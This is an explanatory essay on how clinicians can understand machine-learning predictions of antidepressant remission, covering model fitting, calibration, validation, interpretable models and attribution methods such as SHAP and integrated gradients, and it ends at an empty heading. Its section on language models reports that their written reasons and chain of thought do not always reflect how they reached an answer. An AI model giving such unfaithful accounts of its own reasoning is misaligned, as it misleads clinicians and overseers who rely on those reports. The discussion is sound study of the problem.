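# What clinicians need to understand about a machine-learning prediction: how the model works, or which clinical features drive it

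## Clinical predictions and the question of what a clinician must understand

A clinical prediction model is a formula or computer program that uses facts about a patient to estimate the probability of an outcome, such as a heart attack within ten years or recovery on a particular drug. Doctors have used simple models for decades. Developers now also build them with machine learning, in which a computer learns from past patients' records how to combine the facts, and the resulting calculation can be too long for anyone to follow. Clinicians increasingly have these estimates at hand when they discuss treatment with patients, and researchers disagree about how much clinicians need to understand about how an estimate was produced.

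A patient with severe depression has no job and has already tried one antidepressant that did not help. Her doctor enters these facts into a program, which predicts a 29% chance of remission (the near-disappearance of symptoms) on drug A, an antidepressant. If she asks where the 29% comes from, the doctor might work through the arithmetic with her. A doctor who cannot do that might still know that her severe symptoms, the failed drug and her unemployment lowered the number. Or the doctor might know only that the program's predictions proved accurate when researchers compared them with other patients' outcomes.

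Similar programs exist. The University of Oxford (2026) reports a randomised trial of PETRUSHKA, a tool that helps doctor and patient choose an antidepressant together, in more than 500 adults in Brazil, Canada and the UK. The tool produces a ranked list of drugs from inputs that, according to the medical news site HCPLive (2026), include symptom severity, other illnesses and earlier treatment. *Bridging algorithmic prediction and clinical agency* (Kleinerman, Benrimoh and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype, tried out on 22 physicians, that displayed a probability of remission for each of five antidepressants. The probabilities were simulated, and for one fictional patient with moderate depression they ran from 39% on bupropion to 46% on sertraline. Such predictions are appealing because only about a third of patients reach remission after their first treatment, and choosing the drug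 is still largely what Kleinerman and colleagues call "educated trial-and-error".

### How a model is fitted to past patients

A model's inputs are called its features. A feature can be an age, a symptom score, a laboratory value or anything else someone can record about a patient. Statisticians more often call them "predictors" or "covariates".

To build a model of remission on drug A, researchers collect the records of patients who took the drug, including each patient's features at the start of treatment and whether remission followed. They then choose a type of formula with adjustable numbers, called weights or coefficients, and a computer searches for the weights that make the observed outcomes as probable as possible. The weights then stay fixed, and the formula calculates a new patient's probability of remission from that patient's features.

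Efthimiou, Seo and colleagues (2024) explain in *Developing clinical prediction models* that logistic regression is the usual starting point for outcomes with only two values, such as remission or no remission. It gives each feature a weight and adds up the results. Other machine-learning methods can capture more complicated patterns, such as a feature that matters only in older patients. A random forest averages the results of many decision trees, and a neural network passes the features through layers of intermediate calculations. But these methods typically yield no simple equation, and sometimes even the list of predictors remains unclear, according to *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024), a guideline for reporting studies of prediction models.

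Prediction models for depression differ in how easily a person can follow them. Mulsant, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Precision medicine for depression*, built a decision tree from data on 1,307 US veterans who had not responded after four weeks of treatment. Four characteristics separate the patients with the best chance of responding by week 12 (39.9%) from those with the worst (11.1%): improvement by week 4, better physical health, available results from a genetic test, and no post-traumatic stress disorder. Anyone can trace a patient's path through the tree. Aifred, a neural network described in *Big Data Analytics and AI in Mental Healthcare* (2019), estimates the likelihood of remission for each of four categories of antidepressant, but nobody can trace how it reaches an estimate in the same way. The same is true of the large language models in *Prediction of 12-Week Remission in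 Patients With Depressive Disorder*.

Any fitted model can overfit. If researchers fit many weights to data from few patients, the weights will match chance patterns in that sample. The model then appears excellent when tested on those patients but does badly on new ones.

### An invented model of remission

The following model is invented. No one has fitted it to patients, and the numbers are round ones that make the arithmetic easy.

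> log-odds of remission on drug A = 0.8 − 0.10 × (PHQ-9 score − 15) − 0.7 × (number of failed earlier antidepressants) − 0.5 if unemployed

The PHQ-9 is a questionnaire on which patients rate how often nine symptoms of depression have troubled them over the past two weeks. Each answer scores 0 to 3 points, so the total runs from 0 to 27, and 20 or more indicates severe depression. Researchers commonly count a score below 5 as remission. *Comorbid anxiety predicts lower odds of MDD improvement in a trial* (2024) instead predicted improvement, defined as a score under 10 that had also fallen by at least half. A patient whose score fell from 20 to 6 would feel much better but would still count as a failure in a model that predicts remission. Efthimiou and colleagues warn that such cut-offs are often arbitrary.

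The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so a probability of 75% means odds of 3. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. Modellers use them because a weighted sum can be any number, whereas a probability has to stay between 0 and 1. Log-odds of zero correspond to a probability of 50%, negative values to lower probabilities and positive values to higher ones. The probability for log-odds L is 1 / (1 + e^−L).

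The table shows this calculation for the patient in the consultation, whose PHQ-9 score is 20, and for an employed patient who has a score of 15 and for whom no drug has failed.

| | Score 20, one failed drug, no job | Score 15, no failed drug, a job |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting value | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| PHQ-9 score | −0.5 | 0 |
| Failed antidepressants | −0.7 | 0 |
| Unemployment | −0.5 | 0 |
| Log-odds | −0.9 | 0.8 |
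| Odds | 0.41 | 2.23 |
| Probability of remission | 29% | 69% |

Each weight multiplies the odds by a fixed amount. One more failed drug multiplies them by e^−0.7, or about 0.5, for every patient. In percentage points, however, the effect of a weight depends on the patient's starting probability. Unemployment would lower the second patient's chance from 69% to 57%, but for someone with a score of 27 and three failed drugs, it would lower the chance from about 8% to about 5%. So even though the whole model fits on one line, no single percentage-point figure describes how much unemployment matters in it.

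The weights also describe only how the features were associated with remission among past patients. A feature can help predict remission without causing it. Efthimiou and colleagues advise modellers to prefer features with a known or suspected causal link to the outcome, partly because these are more likely to remain predictive in other settings. They also advise against ruling out other features.

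### Measuring how good the predictions are

A doctor who can do the sum still can't tell from it whether 29% is right. Researchers check this by comparing predictions with outcomes. They look at two properties, and a model can have one without the other.

Discrimination is the model's ability to give higher probabilities to patients who go on to have the outcome than to those who do not. The standard measure is the area under the curve (AUC), also known as the c statistic. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)* (Riley, Archer and colleagues, 2024) explains the AUC as the probability that, given one randomly chosen patient who reached remission and one who did not, the model assigned the higher number to the one who reached remission. A value of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin. What counts as high depends on the field. An AUC of 0.8 might be high where strong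 predictors exist, and 0.6 might be high where prediction is hard.

The AUC depends only on the order of the predictions, not on their size. If every probability from the invented model were halved, so that 69% became 34.5% and 29% became 14.5%, the AUC would stay the same, but the patient in the consultation would hear a very different number.

Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If 200 patients each received a prediction of about 29%, roughly 58 of them should reach remission. If only 40 do, the model's predictions are too high in that range. Researchers usually check this by plotting observed frequency against predicted probability, where a perfectly calibrated model follows the diagonal. Good calibration alone is not enough, because a program that gave every patient starting a first antidepressant the same 33% chance of remission would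 be about right on average but could not tell one patient from another.

*Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of two models of ten-year cardiovascular risk, QRISK2 and NICE Framingham, which had nearly the same AUC in two million British patients (0.771 and 0.776). But NICE Framingham overestimated risk. If treatment started at a predicted risk of 20%, clinicians using NICE Framingham would select 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, almost twice the 110 they would select using QRISK2.

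Even a well-calibrated prediction of 29% describes a group. Riley and colleagues point out that nobody can observe an individual's probability, only whether the event happened. The group may also be more mixed than it looks. In the invented model, a patient with a PHQ-9 score of 25, one failed drug and a job also has log-odds of −0.9, and so also gets 29%. Suppose these patients actually reach remission 35% of the time, and unemployed patients with a score of 20 only 23% of the time. With equal numbers of each, the calibration plot would show perfect agreement at 29%. Van Calster and colleagues use the term "strong calibration" only for agreement at every combination of feature values, and they regard it as utopian.

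*The validation of prediction models deserves more recognition* (Mansmann and Ön, 2025) defines validation as checking a model on patients other than those used to develop it. Internal validation uses patients from the original population. Researchers might fit the model on nine tenths of them, test it on the remaining tenth, and repeat until every tenth has served as the test. This catches overfitting. External validation tests the finished model on a separate dataset, ideally from the kind of clinic where doctors will use it. Riley and colleagues illustrate this with a model that predicts death within 30 days of a heart attack, which researchers developed on 2,188 patients and then tested on 38,642 others. The AUC was 0.81. Predicted risks up to about 15% matched the observed death rates, while those above 20% were too high. The model could still be useful, because doctors were unlikely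 to treat a patient at high risk differently from one at very high risk.

A model that performs well in one place may not do so in another, or in later years, because patients differ between hospitals and countries and care changes over time. Riley and colleagues therefore say that a model is "never completely validated", and Collins and colleagues go further, writing that there is no such thing as a validated prediction model. In psychiatry, the evidence is often weak even for the setting where a model was first tested. Efthimiou and colleagues cite a review of 308 psychiatric prediction models that found most of them at high risk of bias, meaning that flaws in the studies could have distorted the reported performance.

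### Three answers to the patient's doctor

One view is that the doctor should use the 29% only if it comes from an interpretable model, one whose calculation a person can follow from the inputs to the output. On this view, doctors should not use any other kind of model in a consultation, or should at least have a special justification for doing so. The doctor could follow the invented model's calculation by going through the table above line by line.

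A less demanding answer is that the doctor needs to understand only the key clinical features: which inputs matter most to the model, in which direction, roughly how much, and what they mean clinically. Even if drug A's model were a neural network with 200 features, the doctor could tell the patient that her number is low mainly because her symptoms are severe and a previous drug failed, provided that those features are the main influences on the model's prediction.

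According to the remaining answer, clinicians need only performance evidence, which shows how accurate the model is, in which patients, and whether using it improves care. A doctor with good evidence of this kind could tell the patient that about 29 in 100 people with a prediction like hers reached remission, without saying why.

Imrie, Davis and van der Schaar discuss all three positions in *Multiple stakeholders drive diverse interpretability requirements for machine learning in healthcare*. They describe models that are interpretable from the start, suggest that a clinician may want to know which features are typically most important, and report the argument that accuracy matters more than explanation. They see some merit in that argument but want models to be "more than highly predictive", which still requires accuracy. The disagreement is therefore over whether evidence of performance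 is enough. The invented model shows why such evidence is hard to do without. Anyone can inspect its one line of arithmetic, but the model hasn't been tested, so there is no reason to believe the 29%.

### Transparent, interpretable, explainable

Researchers writing on these questions use the same words for different things. Imrie and colleagues define interpretability as the degree to which a person can understand the cause of a prediction, and explainability as interpretability that comes post hoc, from a method applied to the finished model, but they often use the two words interchangeably. Arbelaez Ossa, Starke and colleagues (2022), in *Re-focusing explainability in medicine*, describe a usage that separates them, in which "interpretable" models are those people can read directly, like decision trees, and "explainable" models are complex ones that need extra work, often a second model,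 before anyone can say what they do. They also cite a 2020 systematic review of 85 papers that attempted to define explainability, which found no agreement. They propose shifting the question from how the model works to how doctors and patients can understand its clinical implications, which includes understanding the origin of the data, the risk of bias and the model's performance. An "explanation" in this wide sense includes much of what the previous paragraphs called performance evidence.

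"Transparent" is the most ambiguous of the three terms. Some authors apply it to models that people can read. In TRIPOD, short for "transparent reporting" of prediction models, it describes the published study, so researchers can report a neural network transparently even though no one can follow its calculation. Brereton, Malik and colleagues (2023), in *The Role of Artificial Intelligence Model Documentation in Translational Science*, likewise connect transparency with documentation, and they found descriptions of transparency and explainability "highly variable" across the field.

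"Interpretable" still has the strict meaning given above, that a person can follow the model's calculation. A post hoc explanation is an account of a prediction that a separate method produces after the model is built. A model is explainable if someone can account for how it works in either way, so every interpretable model is explainable, but not the reverse. "Transparent" appears only where a source or a law uses it. These terms describe models, whereas understanding the key clinical features depends on the clinician. A doctor who has never looked at the formula for drug A lacks that understanding, even though the model is fully interpretable.

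## Interpretable models and explanations added afterwards

### Models that a person can follow

The invented model of remission is a logistic regression. A point score is simpler because it replaces the weights with small whole numbers that a doctor can add up in her head. If each 0.5 of log-odds in the invented model counts as one point, with rounding, a patient gets one point for every 5 points above 15 on the PHQ-9, one for each failed antidepressant and one for unemployment. The patient in the consultation has 3 points, which corresponds to a 33% chance of remission, close to the 29% from the full formula. The rounding causes larger errors for some other patients. Someone with a PHQ-9 score of 15, a job and three failed drugs also has 3 points, and therefore a 33% chance, but the full formula gives 21%.

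A decision tree, like the one Mulsant and colleagues built for US veterans, uses a series of questions to sort patients into leaves, each of which holds a probability. Unlike the invented model, a tree can represent a feature that matters only for some patients, because a question may appear on one branch and not on another. However, its predictions can jump suddenly at a cutoff, so if a tree separates patients with a PHQ-9 score of 20 or more from the rest, those who score 19 and 20 may get very different predictions. A tree is also interpretable only while it is short, since one with ten levels of yes-or-no questions can have 1,024 leaves.

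The generalised additive model is less familiar to most doctors. It keeps the sum of a logistic regression but lets each feature's effect follow a curve instead of a straight line:

> log-odds = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₖ(xₖ)

Here x₁ to xₖ are the patient's features, β₀ is a starting value, and the computer learns each function f from the data. The graph of each function, called its shape curve, plots the amount added to the log-odds against the feature's value. A curve for body temperature could show the risk of death rising in both fever and hypothermia, which a straight line cannot do. A reader can reproduce a patient's prediction by adding β₀ to the heights of all the curves at that patient's values. Nothing else affects the prediction. But the amount a feature adds doesn't depend on the patient's other features unless the modeller includes a joint term for a particular pair.

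### Reading contributions off a linear score

In the invented model, each feature's contribution to the log-odds of the patient in the consultation is exact, but it depends on what the patient is compared with. The formula happens to start from a patient with a PHQ-9 score of 15, no failed drugs and a job. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, use the average for comparison instead. In a linear model, a feature's contribution is then its weight times the difference between the patient's value and the average. Suppose that the patients at her clinic have an average PHQ-9 score of 17 and an average of 1.5 failed drugs, and 40% are unemployed.

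| | Compared with score 15, no failed drug, a job | Compared with the clinic's average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting value | 0.8 | −0.65 |
| PHQ-9 score of 20 | −0.5 | −0.3 |
| One failed antidepressant | −0.7 | +0.35 |
| Unemployment | −0.5 | −0.3 |
| Log-odds | −0.9 | −0.9 |

The prediction is 29% in both columns. The failed drug counts most heavily against her in the first column but in her favour in the second, because most patients at this clinic have tried more drugs than she has. Both columns are correct, so a doctor's statement that the failed drug lowered her chances is incomplete without "compared with someone who has not tried any".

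During the COVID-19 pandemic, a hospital system in New York showed its doctors contributions of this kind. *A validated, real-time prediction model for favorable outcomes in hospitalized COVID-19 patients* (Razavian, Major and colleagues, 2020) describes a model that estimates the probability that a patient will go the next 96 hours without dying, entering intensive care, needing substantial oxygen support or coming back after discharge. The team first trained complex models on 65 variables, the best of which combined 500 decision trees. They then replaced it with a logistic regression that used about a fifth of the variables. Both models had an AUC between 0.95 and 0.96 on patients held back for testing.

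The logistic regression first converts each measurement to its rank among the training patients, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. Doctors who hover over a patient's score see a list of features, each with a percentage that comes from this formula:

> cᵢ = βᵢxᵢ / Σⱼ |βⱼxⱼ|

The top of the fraction is the feature's weight times the patient's value. The bottom adds up these products for all the features, ignoring their signs, so the percentages total 100 when their signs are also ignored. A percentage therefore gives a feature's share of the total, but not the size of the total. The method compares each value with a rank of zero, not with the average. Blood urea nitrogen, a measure of kidney function, has a weight of −1.30, so a patient with an ordinary value, at rank 0.5, still gets a contribution of −0.65 from that feature. Under Lundberg and Lee's formula, the same value would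 contribute about zero.

Doctors could use the list to catch mistakes. Razavian and colleagues mention that a doctor who saw a wrongly recorded breathing rate could discount the score. The list also exposed a flaw in the model by accurately showing that it treated abnormally low temperatures as mildly protective. The model gave temperature a single weight, so its predicted risk could only rise or fall steadily with temperature, but the true risk rises at both extremes. The team had noticed a similar bend in the relationship between oxygen flow and risk, and had split oxygen flow into three ranges with a separate weight for each, which amounts to a crude shape curve.

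### Why boosted trees and neural networks are hard to follow

The 500 trees that the hospital chose not to install were boosted trees, which means that the computer built them one after another, each correcting part of the error left by the earlier ones, and added up their outputs. Each tree had at most five leaves, so anyone could follow one of them. But a patient ends up in one leaf of every tree, and the prediction depends on the sum of 500 numbers. To find out how temperature affected that sum, a doctor would have to collect every tree that uses temperature, whatever the cut-off, and in many of them another feature determines whether temperature is checked at all.

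Each unit in a neural network multiplies every input by a weight, adds the results and passes the sum through a simple function, such as one that turns negative numbers into zero. The next layer uses these outputs as its inputs. A modest network with 200 features and two layers of 100 units has 30,100 weights, not counting constants. Imrie and colleagues grant that the entire formula could be written out, but add that this does not make a network interpretable. The PHQ-9 score has no single weight, and how much it matters depends on which units output zero for this patient, which in turn depends on all her other features.

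Both kinds of model are hard to follow partly because they are large and partly because they contain many interactions. Features interact when the effect of one on the prediction depends on the value of another. If a model were just a sum of 200 separate contributions, a doctor could sort them and read the top five. When features interact, their contributions are no longer separate, so any method that lists a contribution for each feature needs a rule for dividing up the joint effects.

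### Shapley values

The best-known rule for dividing them comes from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to share out what a group earns together among its members, according to what each member adds. Lundberg and Lee applied it to predictions under the name SHAP, with the features as the members and the prediction as the earnings. The calculation starts from a baseline prediction, made without the patient's own feature values. It then brings in her features one at a time and records how far the prediction moves at each step. Since the size of a step can depend on which features came before, the calculation goes through every possible order, and a feature's Shapley value is the average of its steps. As a formula, with M features in all and v(S) for the prediction when the model has only the features in the set S:

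> φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over all sets S of features that leave out feature i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The fraction with the factorials is the share of feature orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i.

A model with two features, A and B, might predict a risk of 20% for a patient with neither, 30% for a patient with either one alone and 80% for a patient with both. The calculation compares a patient who has both features with one who has neither.

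| Order | Step for A | Step for B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A first, then B | 20 to 30: +10 | 30 to 80: +50 |
| B first, then A | 30 to 80: +50 | 20 to 30: +10 |
| Average | +30 | +30 |

Each feature gets 30 points, and together they account for the whole rise from 20% to 80%. It is tempting to conclude that without A her predicted risk would be 50%. In fact it would be 30%, a fall of 50 points. Now consider another model in which the risk is again 20% with neither feature and 80% with both, but 50% with either alone. Its Shapley values are also 30 and 30, and here taking one feature away really does lower the prediction by 30 points. A bar chart of Shapley values would look identical for the two models, although a patient who can change only one of the features would get much better news from the first. (Whether changing the feature would change her actual risk, and not just the prediction,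 is a separate matter.)

Sharing a joint effect equally matches most people's sense of fairness. Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, showed 34 people recruited online a small tree in which fever and cough together raised the risk of a disease from 20 to 80, and asked them to divide the 60 points between the two symptoms. The most common answer was 30 each, as in SHAP. But 20 was the average risk across all patients in that tree, and people with only one symptom, or none, had a risk of about zero. A reader who took "cough: 30" to mean that a patient without the cough would have a risk of 50 would therefore be wrong by about 50 points. The experiment did not test what people would predict from the division.

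Even the ranking of features can mislead. *Shapley Sets* (2023) gives the example of a model that computes X₁ + 2X₂X₃, where each feature averages zero and the patient has the value 1 for all three. All three features get equal credit, but setting either X₂ or X₃ to zero lowers the output twice as much as setting X₁ to zero.

Lundberg and colleagues offer a partial remedy, SHAP interaction values, which separate a feature's own effect from its joint effects with each of the other features. In the model with risks of 20%, 30% and 80%, each feature's 30 points consist of 10 from its own effect and 20 from its half of a 40-point joint effect. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) recommends these values for finding interactions that would otherwise go unnoticed. They are useful to a developer with time to examine them, but 65 features form 2,080 pairs, and a screen in a consultation can show a handful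 at most. The values also don't cover interactions among three or more features.

Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley values are the only additive attributions with three desirable properties: they add up to the prediction, a missing feature gets no credit, and a feature's credit never falls when the model changes so that the feature has more effect. Lundberg and colleagues showed that an earlier method for tree models lacks the third property, because it gave cough less credit in a tree where cough mattered more. The proof doesn't specify what it means for a model to lack a feature. Most models cannot run with a missing input, so a value has to be filled in. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, distinguish two main ways of doing this. One uses values from other patients regardless of what is known about this one, which can create impossible patients, such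 as one with three failed antidepressants who has never had treatment. The other uses only values that are plausible given the patient's remaining features. This avoids impossible patients, but it can credit a feature that the model never uses if that feature is correlated with one the model does use. The two methods agree only when the features are independent of one another, which is rare for clinical features.

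Computing exact Shapley values is also often impractical, because the number of sets in the formula doubles with each feature, and 65 features give about 37 billion billion sets. Programs therefore usually estimate the values from a sample of these sets. For decision trees, Lundberg and colleagues found a faster method that gives exact values, and they used it to explain a prediction from 1,000 trees in less than a tenth of a second.

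### Integrated gradients, counterfactuals and rules

Neural networks allow another kind of attribution, because their output usually changes smoothly as the inputs change. The gradient for a feature is the rate at which the prediction moves when that feature moves slightly. On its own it can miss an important feature. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of an output that climbs from 0 to 1 as the input goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, although the feature is responsible for the entire output. Their method, integrated gradients, instead follows the whole route from a baseline x′ to the patient x:

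> attribution for feature i = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

F is the model. As α goes from 0 to 1, the input moves in a straight line from the baseline to the patient. The program measures the gradient for each feature along the way, averages it, and multiplies the average by the feature's change from baseline to patient. As with Shapley values, the results add up to the difference between the patient's prediction and the baseline's. If the two-feature risk varies smoothly between its four known values (as 20 + 10a + 10b + 40ab, with a and b running from 0 to 1), integrated gradients also gives each feature 30 points, so it hides the interaction too.

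These methods can give different results for the same prediction. Sundararajan and colleagues describe a model that outputs the smaller of two inputs. Both inputs have a baseline of 0, and their actual values are 1 and 3. Integrated gradients attributes the whole output to the first input, because it is the smaller one all along the path from the baseline to the actual values. The Shapley calculation attributes half to each input. The researchers comment that preferring one result over the other seems "somewhat subjective".

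A counterfactual explanation states what would have to be different for the model to give a different answer, rather than assigning credit to features. Someone first chooses the different answer, for instance a predicted chance of remission of at least 50%. A program then searches for small changes to the patient's features that would produce it. In the invented model, the patient in the consultation would reach 50% with a PHQ-9 score of 11 instead of 20. A score of 16 and a job would also be enough, as would a score of 18 and no failed drug, although the patient's treatment history can't be changed. Imrie and colleagues point out that counterfactuals require only the ability to query the model, and that they are not unique. They also warn that a feature may still matter even if a counterfactual leaves it unchanged. For example, a doctor who saw only the counterfactual with a score of 11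 could easily conclude, wrongly, that employment played no part.

For the two-feature model, a counterfactual shows that if the patient lacked either feature, the model would predict 30%, below the 50% threshold. The Shapley values did not show this.

Another option is to approximate the complex model with rules. A program runs the model on many patients, treats its predictions as the outcomes, and fits a short decision tree or a list of if-then statements to them. For the two-feature model, it might produce "if A and B, high risk; otherwise low". This states the interaction in a form a doctor can remember, but it groups patients at 20% risk with those at 30%. Imrie and colleagues describe such rules as a proxy for the underlying model, with a trade-off between how simple they are and how accurately they reproduce it. The same approach can produce an equation instead of rules.

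### Fidelity, and explanations that disagree

An explanation's fidelity is how closely it matches what the model computes. Fidelity does not measure whether the model is right. The hospital's display showed low temperature as protective, which matched the model perfectly but was poor clinical guidance.

The fidelity of a list of rules is easy to measure by running the rules and the model on new patients and counting how often they agree. Attributions are harder to check. The fact that they add up to the prediction is little evidence of fidelity, as the two-feature model shows. A doctor might treat its attributions as a small model that starts at 20% and adds 30 percentage points for each feature present. This matches the real model for patients with both features or neither, but for patients with one feature it gives 50%, while the real model gives 30%.

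*Before the Clinic* (Bakumenko, Masino and Hoelscher, 2025) lists several checks that developers can run before doctors see any explanations. In a deletion test, they remove the features that the explanation ranks highest and see whether the prediction changes substantially. They can also scramble the model and check that the explanations change, because an explanation that stays the same cannot be describing the original model. And they can check that nearly identical patients get similar explanations. Sundararajan and colleagues noticed that deletion tests can mislead, because a case with features removed may be unlike any in the training data, and the prediction may drop for that reason alone.

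Developers who try several explanation methods often get different answers. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used such methods at work, and 21 said they had often seen methods disagree about the same prediction. The interviewees cared about which features ranked highest, in what order and with what sign. The researchers measured agreement partly by the share of top features that two explanations have in common. If one method puts symptom severity, failed drugs and unemployment at the top and another puts symptom severity, age and sleep there, the agreement is one third. They compared six methods on four datasets, and the methods often disagreed, whatever the type of model. They also showed 24 data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations. In 86% of the responses, the participants either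 used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to decide. The people interviewed worked in technology and finance, not in hospitals, but they were specialists, and a doctor is unlikely to be better placed to choose between explanations.

Some of this disagreement is harmless. According to Sarpong and Commey, it usually makes little sense to ask which of two attributions is correct, because they are answers to different questions. They want researchers to report the baseline and other assumptions alongside the numbers. The table of the patient's contributions supports their view, since the failed drug's contribution changed sign there without any error or complex model. But a doctor normally sees one chart from one method. If the chart doesn't show what the patient is being compared with, the doctor will assume a comparison, perhaps with a healthy person or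 the previous patient, and may then tell the patient something the numbers don't support.

### The charge of apparent understanding

Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021), in *Beware Explanations from AI in Health Care*, object to post hoc explanations as such. They accept interpretable models, where the function that produces the prediction is also the explanation. They describe post hoc methods as fitting a second, simpler function to the outputs of the first. The second function cannot match the first perfectly, or the two would be the same. The reasons it supplies are therefore "not necessarily the actual reasons" for the prediction, and doctors think they understand the model better when they do not, which Babic and colleagues call "ersatz understanding". They add that a tiny change in the input may produce a very different explanation, and that an imperfect explanation can mislead people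 investigating a mistake.

Concerns like these lead some scholars, most prominently the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, to prefer interpretable models when the stakes are high. Babic and colleagues would instead allow black-box models in much of medicine, judge them by clinical trials, and stop requiring explanations.

Their description fits rules and other simplified stand-ins for a model better than it fits Shapley values. Exact Shapley values for tree models come from the model's own outputs, without training a second model. But they compress thousands of interacting effects into one number per feature. Readers fill in what is missing, usually by assuming that the effects add up, so a doctor can still get a false impression of the model even though every number on the screen is correct.

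Imperfection alone does not stop an approximation from giving understanding. The point score for remission is also an imperfect approximation. It is off by 4 percentage points for the patient in the consultation and by 12 after three failed drugs, but a doctor who knows this can use it sensibly. Lundberg and Lee define an explanation of a complex model as "any interpretable approximation of the original model". Imrie and colleagues accept that some of their methods yield only a proxy, but still find them valuable for discovering that a model relies on something it shouldn't. *The AI/ML Wars* (2022), a commentary prompted in part by the article by Babic and colleagues, says that the black box continues to make the decisions, while the explanation helps people understand and question it. A rough explanation can be enough for that purpose. A chart that shows a hospital's identification number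 among the top features gives people reason to question the model, even if the exact size of the bar is meaningless.

Babic and colleagues concede that many different approximations may help researchers generate hypotheses to test, but they oppose making explanations a condition for approving a device. A doctor in a consultation is in a harder position than the researchers, because she has one explanation, little time and no means of testing it. So the reply holds only where someone has already measured how faithful the explanations are to the model, and only for the kind of statement that was measured. If tests show that a method reliably finds the three most influential features, she is justified in naming those features, but not in saying how much the prediction would change without one of them.

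The doctor can answer that question better by changing the model's inputs and running it again, which Babic and colleagues themselves recommend. They suggest letting users try different inputs, as a neonatologist and expectant parents might do with a decision aid about resuscitating an extremely premature baby. If the doctor changes "unemployed" to "employed", the new output comes from the model itself and reflects any interactions between inputs. This counterfactual is perfectly faithful to the model for that one patient and that one change. However, it describes only the model, and it can mislead if the altered patient resembles nobody in the training data.

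### Reasons written by a language model

Large language models, which some researchers have tried as predictors of remission, can supply an explanation without any extra method. Asked for a patient's chance of remission, such a model may write that severe symptoms and a failed drug point to a low probability, and then give 30%. This explanation is more output from the same model, even though it resembles the doctor's own account of the 29%. The model has learned to produce such text, and nothing in how it does so guarantees that the factors it names are the ones that influenced the number. An attribution method, by contrast, examines how the prediction depends on the inputs.

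*When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) discusses chain of thought, the text that many recent models generate before their answer. Developers train models to write this text as steps that read like logical reasoning. The steps feed into the answer and tend to make it more accurate, so they are part of the process, unlike a justification that the model writes after giving its prediction. But most of the computation takes place in the network's numerical layers and never appears as text, and the experiments that Lack and colleagues cite found that the written steps do not always reflect how the model reached its answer. Some products show users a summary written by a smaller model instead of the steps themselves.

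The checks for other explanations also apply here. If the explanation lists the failed drug as the main reason, someone can delete it from the patient's record and run the model again several times, since its output may vary. If the probability stays around 30%, the stated reason was not what kept it low. Each test covers one reason for one patient, and few doctors will run it during a consultation.

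Lack and colleagues conclude that developers and trainers should actively discourage people from asking models to give reasons for their outputs. Their paper is an argument and reports no experiment of its own, and "not always" means that the written steps may sometimes be accurate. A doctor can also verify some statements in the written reasons, for example that the patient has already tried an SSRI or that a guideline recommends a certain dose. But she could confirm every one of these statements and still not know why the model arrived at 30%.

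## What it means to understand a model's key clinical features

Understanding a model's key clinical features has several parts, and a doctor can know some without the others. A doctor may know which features matter most, in which direction and roughly how much, and may also know the range of values for which this holds, how the developers measured each feature, and what they left out. The table lists these parts for the invented model of remission. Its last three rows add details that are not in the formula and are also invented.

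| What the doctor knows | In the invented model |
| --- | --- |
| Which features enter | PHQ-9 score, number of failed antidepressants, employment |
| Which matter most | Failed drugs, then PHQ-9 score, then employment |
| In which direction | A higher score, more failed drugs and unemployment all lower the chance of remission |
| How much | Each failed drug halves the odds; unemployment lowers them as much as 5 extra points on the PHQ-9 |
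| Over what range | The data covered PHQ-9 scores from 10 to 27 and up to three failed drugs |
| How measured | Patients completed the PHQ-9 in the week before treatment; a drug counts as failed after six weeks at full dose without remission |
| What was left out | Anxiety, alcohol use, psychotherapy, length of the episode |

A doctor who has learned all this still can't calculate the 29%, because the table omits the formula's starting value of 0.8. If that value were 1.8, every row would still be true, but the patient in the consultation would have a 52% chance of remission. The doctor has learned how patients compare with one another. Once the program displays 29%, she can work out that the same patient with no failed drug would have about a 45% chance, since the odds would double. With a neural network of 200 features, she would know the effects of only the handful that matter most, and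 "halves the odds" might be true only on average, because the features interact.

The list of three features gives her almost none of this. It doesn't even show whether severe symptoms raise or lower the chance of remission. This model predicts whether a patient's score will fall below 5, and a patient who starts at 25 has further to go. From the list alone, she might guess that severely ill patients do better because they have more room to improve, which could well be right for a model that instead predicts how many points a score will fall.

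The range of the features in the data, how they were measured and what the model omits matter most when a patient is unusual. For someone with a PHQ-9 score of 15, a job and six failed drugs, the formula gives a 3% chance of remission, but nobody in the data had tried more than three drugs, so the figure is an extrapolation. If the patient in the consultation stopped her earlier antidepressant after ten days because of nausea, her doctor might record the drug as failed. It wasn't a failure by the developers' definition, so her prediction should be 45% instead of 29%. If she also drinks heavily, the doctor knows that the model doesn't include drinking as a feature. The doctor can't simply lower the prediction, though, because the weight for unemployment already includes part of the effect of drinking if heavy drinkers in the data were more often unemployed.

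Features are particularly hard to measure in psychiatry, where many are ratings. *Individualized prediction of three- and six-year outcomes of psychosis* notes that its model describes patients through constructs such as "insight", while a clinician's judgement is more global and starts in the waiting room. The paper still suggests that clinicians could use the model's important features, such as high social needs or low quality of life, alongside its prediction.

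### The whole clinic and one patient

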